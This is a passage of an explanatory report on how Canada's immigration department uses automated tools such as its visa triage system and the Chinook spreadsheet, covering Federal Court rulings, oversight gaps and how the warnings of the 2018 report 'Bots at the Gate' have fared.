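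The IRCC entries include AI-assisted medical and immigration assessments. Das and colleagues grouped these with other systems that rely on material people submit, such as documents and long written explanations, and warned that software may oversimplify ambiguous material. The register has little information about how officers compensate for this, and entries across the register rarely describe staff training. The researchers studied only the entries, so their findings are about disclosure and can't show how well any tool performs.

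IRCC's own web page, *Uses of technology across the department*, is probably more useful to an applicant. It describes where the department uses its tools and links to the assessments it has completed. Applicants cannot learn from either list whether software affected their file. A second version of the register is due by the end of 2026, and the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* promises information on training data, bias and quality checks. In June 2026 officials reported that a draft was on schedule.

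### Did the report cause the Directive?

The Directive came out six months after "Bots at the Gate" called for a binding "Standard or Directive", but work on it had begun before the report was published, according to Ashley Casovan, who helped write the Directive at the Secretariat. She told The Logic that the work started in early 2018, prompted by IRCC's plan to automate part of its visa processing. (She remembered the pilot as being for students from China; IRCC's own account describes visitor applications.) Casovan also mentioned discussions in the G7 and the failure of Phoenix, a new federal payroll system, which had made officials nervous about large software projects.

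Lowenstein and McKenzie, two law students who joined the report's launch in Ottawa, largely confirm this. They wrote that the Secretariat was already partway through drafting its rules in September 2018, and that its work had provided the "backbone" of *Bots at the Gate*. Casovan might have wanted credit for her own team, but the students had been lobbying for the report and had reason to play up its influence. The Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* also lists a first draft of the Directive from 2018. Molnar traced the idea for the report to early 2018, when she first read about the new immigration tools. Both projects were probably reactions to the same plans at IRCC.

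The report could still have changed the Directive before it was final. Over three days in September 2018, the team met the Secretariat, IRCC, the border agency, the Prime Minister's Office and several MPs, among others. Lowenstein and McKenzie called the meeting with the Secretariat "particularly animated", and Molnar later described her discussions with it as positive. Comparing the 2018 draft with the March 2019 text would show whether any changes match the report's demands. Without that comparison, it is fair to credit the report only with adding public pressure to work that was already under way.

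### Later uses of the report

Politicians and officials have continued to use the report. MP Matthew Green read its warning about torture to a witness at a hearing of the House of Commons ethics committee. He asked whether Canada had a legal or moral obligation to remove technology that increased the risk of error, according to openparliament.ca. IRCC has hosted the slides in which Molnar presented her analysis, so the department knew about the criticism.

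The most direct successor to *Bots at the Gate* is the Citizen Lab's *To Surveil and Predict* (2020), a study of algorithmic policing in Canada from the same two publishers. It has firmer evidence of use than the 2018 report. The police in Vancouver and Saskatoon confirmed that they were using or developing predictive tools, although other forces claimed legal privilege, demanded high fees or sent no records.

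The 2020 study's recommendations are similar to those in "Bots at the Gate". It also called for moratoriums, in its case on police tools that process large historical data sets, and for the disclosure of every system in use. It urged provincial governments to adopt directives with mandatory impact assessments, as the federal government had by then done for its own departments. Its recommendation on source code was more flexible than Gill and Molnar's, because it accepted that police might sometimes show their code only to public bodies and independent experts, in confidence.

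## Visa triage and Chinook: testing the warnings against practice

IRCC keeps the rules of its visa triage system secret because it says publishing them would help people commit fraud. But enough is public about that system, and about Chinook, a tool that summarizes application files, to check many of Gill and Molnar's warnings against both.

### How the triage system sorts visitors

*Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) is the fullest outside account. Nalbandian read IRCC documents and interviewed public servants, although 89% of the 198 people she approached did not take part. IRCC started with visitor visas because many of the applications were simple and a mistaken refusal did less damage than one in a permanent residence case. Online applications from China and India also supplied plenty of structured data. Those two countries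 accounted for 52% of all visitor applications in 2018.

An application goes through four steps:

1. Rules written by experienced officers pick out files that need a full review, for example because of possible criminality or because a child is travelling alone and needs a consent letter.
2. Rules that software found in old applications sort the remaining files into three tiers, from simple to highly complex.
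3. The system approves the eligibility of everyone in Tier 1. Officers decide eligibility for Tiers 2 and 3.
4. An officer checks whether each applicant is admissible and makes the final decision.

Past decisions become rules in the second step. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, software can scan a large number of old files to estimate how likely an officer would be to approve a similar one. The department turns the patterns into if-then statements. A simplified rule might be that if an applicant has held a Canadian visa in the past ten years and has no adverse record, then the system approves eligibility. (The real rules are secret, but IRCC has given previous approval in that period as an example of what makes a file routine.)

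Lawyers, policy staff, officers and data analysts review the rules before the department uses them, and the system can't add or change rules by itself. IRCC's developers also considered models that people could not interpret, but these performed only a little better, Nalbandian learned, so the department chose a readable one. That was a good decision, and it answers much of the worry about software that nobody can explain.

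It is less clear what data the software was trained on. Nalbandian reported that it was trained on applications that officers had approved between 2015 and 2017, but IRCC's own description suggests that the data included refusals as well. Without refusals, the software could learn what successful applicants had in common but not what set them apart from unsuccessful ones.

To check the system, the department gives officers 10% of each day's Tier 1 files without telling them that the system has already approved eligibility. Up to February 2020, the officers and the system agreed 99% of the time. This is good evidence that the system rarely approves people whom officers would have turned down. The check can't detect the opposite mistake, because a straightforward applicant whom the rules send to Tier 3 never enters the sample. That mistake matters more to Gill and Molnar's argument. The check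 also compares the system with the officers, as in the invented example of groups A and B, so it can't reveal a bias that the officers share with the old decisions.

In January 2022 IRCC extended the system to visitor visa applications from all other countries. By then it had helped process more than a million applications, and IRCC (2022) reported that it could assess routine files 87% faster. That figure covers only the eligibility stage of the simplest files, not the total wait for a visa. The department had spent about $15 million on advanced analytics over five years, mostly on salaries, hardware and software.

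IRCC's impact assessment rated the system Level II, or moderate impact. The safeguards include a review of the rules for discriminatory effects, built-in privacy protections and officers' power to overturn an eligibility finding. But in the pilot, officers had instructions not to reopen a Tier 1 finding unless they found something new while checking admissibility or the passport.

The peer review offers limited reassurance. The National Research Council, a federal research body, wrote it in 2018, before the Directive existed, and IRCC acknowledges in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) that the review does not cover everything relevant to the Directive. The council called the methodology "excellent", but Nalbandian pointed out that this was the government assessing itself.

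IRCC has since used the same approach for families. It already had one tool for spouses and partners applying from within Canada, and in May 2024 it added two for those applying from abroad, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister. The tools can approve the eligibility of both the applicant and the sponsor in routine cases, and officers assess the other cases.

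### Chinook and the affidavit

Chinook is an Excel-based tool that puts applicants' information from the Global Case Management System, IRCC's main case system, into a spreadsheet. It does not sort or approve applications. The Federal Court described how it works in *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024). One module displays facts such as age and marital status in columns, and officers can open the application materials alongside it. Officers make the decision in another module, which offers ready-made reasons for refusal that they can adapt. They can also write working notes, which a user manual compares to a "post-it note". IRCC deletes all of this material daily.

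IRCC had been using Chinook since 2018, but most immigration lawyers first heard of it in July 2021, as Mach (2026), in *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools*, reported. Andie DaPonte, then a director at the department, described the tool in an affidavit for *Ocran v. Canada*, a case about a refused study permit. (An access request that IRCC (2022) answered mentions an affidavit by the same official in another case around April 2021, so a few people may have known slightly earlier.)

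Chinook is not AI, and IRCC has complained that journalists and academics mistake it for AI. But a tool can influence a decision without using AI. Chinook assists human judgment, so it falls within the broad definition of an automated decision system used in "Bots at the Gate". IRCC's online list of tools includes a spreadsheet aid, evidently Chinook, and gives the status of its impact assessment as "In progress".

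Chinook can also display risk indicators, which alert officers to trends that concern IRCC. Some may come from the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which the department launched in 2023 and which does use machine learning. The tool finds combinations of facts that recur in past applications where officers confirmed fraud or another problem, then scans new temporary residence applications for them. Staff in a risk assessment unit decide whether to investigate a match and pass the results of any investigation to the officer handling the file.

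IRCC told the minister that the tool doesn't automatically put red flags on files and that officers deciding applications don't see its output directly. The court in *Mehrara* also had evidence of a "firewall" and an anti-bias process between the tool's findings and the indicators in Chinook. Still, of everything IRCC now uses, the tool comes closest to the fraud flag that Gill and Molnar warned about. It learns from cases in which officers found fraud, and officers find more fraud where they look harder. Human review could correct for this if investigators often drop weak matches, but neither the briefing nor the judgment gives figures on how often they do.

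### What the Federal Court has decided

Abigail Ocran, a 28-year-old from Ghana, wanted to study business administration in Calgary at her uncle's expense. In December 2020 an officer refused her a study permit, doubting that she had enough money or would leave Canada afterwards. She argued that the refusal was unreasonable and the procedure unfair. The government raised Chinook itself because it wanted a ruling on whether court records were deficient without the deleted spreadsheets. The Federal Court (2022) dismissed Ocran's application on ordinary grounds and declined to rule on the spreadsheets because the two sides did not disagree about them. Christian (2022), in *Canada Study Permit Litigation*, described the lawsuit as a test case in which IRCC had hoped for judicial approval of Chinook and did not get it.

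According to the Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association (CILA), the applicant in *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023) argued that an officer in Ankara had refused him a work permit based on AI in the form of Chinook. Justice Brown rejected the argument. He wrote that an officer had made the decision and that the court's job was to judge whether it was fair and reasonable, regardless of any use of AI, because to hold otherwise "would elevate process over substance."

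That phrase is odd in a field of law where fair process is a central concern. The ruling also rested on little evidence. Prehar, in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, noted that nobody had explained to the court how Chinook works and that the government had not rebutted the applicant's description of it. The judge accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, which IRCC would deny. But in July 2026, Karas's *AI and accountability* still called *Haghshenas* the leading authority.

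Later in 2023 the court rejected another challenge in *Raja v. Canada* because the applicant had no evidence that Chinook had affected his case. Applicants did better when they attacked the officer's reasons. In *Safarian v. Canada*, Justice Grammond set aside a study permit refusal because its stock phrases made no sense on the facts. In *Khosravi v. Canada*, he criticised an officer for not considering the applicant's study plan. He did not know whether Chinook had caused the omission, but he warned that a decision may well be unreasonable if such a tool gives the officer "a truncated vision of the application".

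The court examined Chinook most closely in *Mehrara*, decided in October 2024. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, had been admitted to a master's programme in management. She explained that the pandemic had halted her production business and that she wanted the skills to build another. The officer saw no "logical progression" in the plan and doubted that she would go home. Mehrara's lawyers argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion by improperly constraining her judgment, and that the court record was incomplete without the deleted material.

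Justice Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had not dealt with Mehrara's detailed evidence. He rejected the arguments about Chinook, finding that the claim of fettering was speculative, that the file had no risk indicator, and that the spreadsheet only organised information available elsewhere. But he added that deleting everything daily "may not reflect best practice", especially in cases involving risk indicators.

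Mehrara won a new decision without finding out what difference Chinook had made. An applicant who wants to challenge the tool itself has to show that it affected the outcome, and the best evidence may no longer exist. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* sensibly concluded that judicial review is a poor way to learn how the government uses technology, and recommended access to information requests and changes to the law instead. The cases that reach judgment may also not be typical, since Prehar reported that many challenges to Chinook ended in settlements. The lack of a court finding against Chinook is therefore weak evidence that the tool does no harm.

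*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) surveys the Chinook cases but discusses no case later than *Mehrara*. *Hussein v. Canada*, the 2025 ruling that Karas thought might be the most consequential, concerned a lawyer's conduct rather than the department's. The lawyer had relied on research software that invented legal authorities, and had not checked them or told the court.

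### Does the software steer the officer?

IRCC tells critics that its tools cannot refuse an application or recommend a refusal, and that an officer makes every negative decision. The lawyers who study these tools don't claim otherwise. Their objection, as Karina Juma put it to Mach, is that a tool has in effect made a recommendation if the way it sorts or presents information leads an officer to a different result.

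This could happen through automation bias, in which a person accepts a computer's wrong answer or misses a problem because the computer didn't flag it. An officer who knows that a file is in Tier 3 might treat that as a warning, even though the tier is supposed to measure complexity and the applicant may be eligible. An officer reading a row in a spreadsheet might never open the study plan. The bias can also help applicants. Nalbandian was concerned that officers would accept Tier 1 approvals without question, particularly if they had heard about the 99% agreement.

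IRCC teaches officers that they should not refuse an application just because a tool did not approve it automatically. That is the right message, but the briefing contains no evidence that the training works.

The evidence on the other side is also thin. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, who represented Mehrara, told Mach that she had acted for several hundred applicants and that many had submitted complete applications but received generic refusals unrelated to their evidence. She blamed both the technology and pressure on officers to work quickly. But lawyers mostly meet applicants IRCC has refused. In January 2022 an MP asked why refusal rates for study permits had "increased significantly" since Chinook's introduction in March 2018, according to openparliament.ca (2022). Even if refusal rates did rise, the timing alone couldn't separate Chinook's effect from the effects of the pandemic or changes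 in who was applying.

IRCC could measure the effect by extending its own blind check, giving officers some Tier 3 files with no sign of the tier and comparing the refusal rate with that for other Tier 3 files. For Chinook, it could ask two officers to decide the same application, one with the spreadsheet and one with the main case system. Neither the 2022 announcement nor the 2026 briefing gives refusal rates by tier or nationality. The clearest measured difference between nationalities is still the Auditor General's finding about Haitian spouses and partners, which concerns waiting times rather than refusals.

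### IRCC's 2026 strategy

In February 2026, IRCC published its first *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which reports that the department's automation has assessed more than 7 million applications for temporary and permanent residence. Its use of automation has grown considerably since a pilot for two countries. The figure doesn't show how many of those applicants were approved automatically or what happened to the rest.

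IRCC says in the strategy that it does not use autonomous AI agents that can refuse applications and does not plan to adopt fully autonomous AI. It also promises not to use "black box" models, whose logic people can't follow, to make decisions on applications. Both commitments are worthwhile but narrower than they sound. Software already gives final approval to some electronic travel authorisations without an officer, and it did the same for some Ukrainians under a temporary emergency programme. The department also uses opaque models for other work, such as sorting the about 4 million client emails it receives through the system each year.

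The fraud experiments may prove more contentious. IRCC is testing software that looks for signs of tampering in documents such as academic records and bank statements. The strategy also describes a system that could flag inconsistent information or irregular travel patterns for a person to investigate. The International Human Rights Program had warned in 2018 that travel patterns could mislead a tool. But IRCC does have a fraud problem. It confirmed to Alota (2026), in *AI Reshaping Canada’s Immigration Fraud Battle*, that it had encountered fraudulent applications made with AI, though it did not disclose how many.

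Since October 2025 the department has also had a dedicated outside critic, the AI Monitor for Immigration in Canada and Internationally (AIMICI). Its co-founders include Moayyed, Juma and Will Tao, whose thesis called for procedural protections in the immigration statute. IRCC told the group that its feedback had been crucial to the strategy. Juma called the strategy a good start, but said it explained which types of tools officers use and not always how they use them. IRCC now includes officers' decision notes with refusal letters, a change that *Explaining application refusals* (2025) announced. Applicants can therefore see an officer's reasons without going to court, although the notes may not show how a tool influenced those reasons.

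### Which warnings came true

Gill and Molnar were largely right that automation would spread to harder questions. The Integrity Trends Analysis Tool now helps officials judge whether someone is a risk. Eligibility in a spousal application normally depends on the relationship being genuine, so the spousal tools presumably accept some marriages as genuine before an officer looks at them. Yet the much easier job of checking whether an application is complete can still involve a person. In IRCC's example of study permit sorting, an officer confirms that the required documents are there.

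They were also right to worry about secrecy, given that Chinook was in use for three years before most lawyers knew it existed.

The worst outcomes that *Bots at the Gate* warned of have not happened. In IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), the department denied automating decisions on humanitarian applications or pre-removal risk assessments, and neither appears in its list of automated decision tools. The closest it has come to automating refugee protection decisions is in private sponsorship, where a tool approves the sponsor's part of routine applications and an officer decides the refugee's part.

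Outsiders can't check whether the tools make officers refuse more people, or more people from particular countries. Refusal rates by country are not enough to tell, because they reflect differences between applicants as well as any effect of the software. A test would require the triage rules and a record of what each officer saw, but IRCC keeps the rules secret and has routinely deleted Chinook's part of the record.
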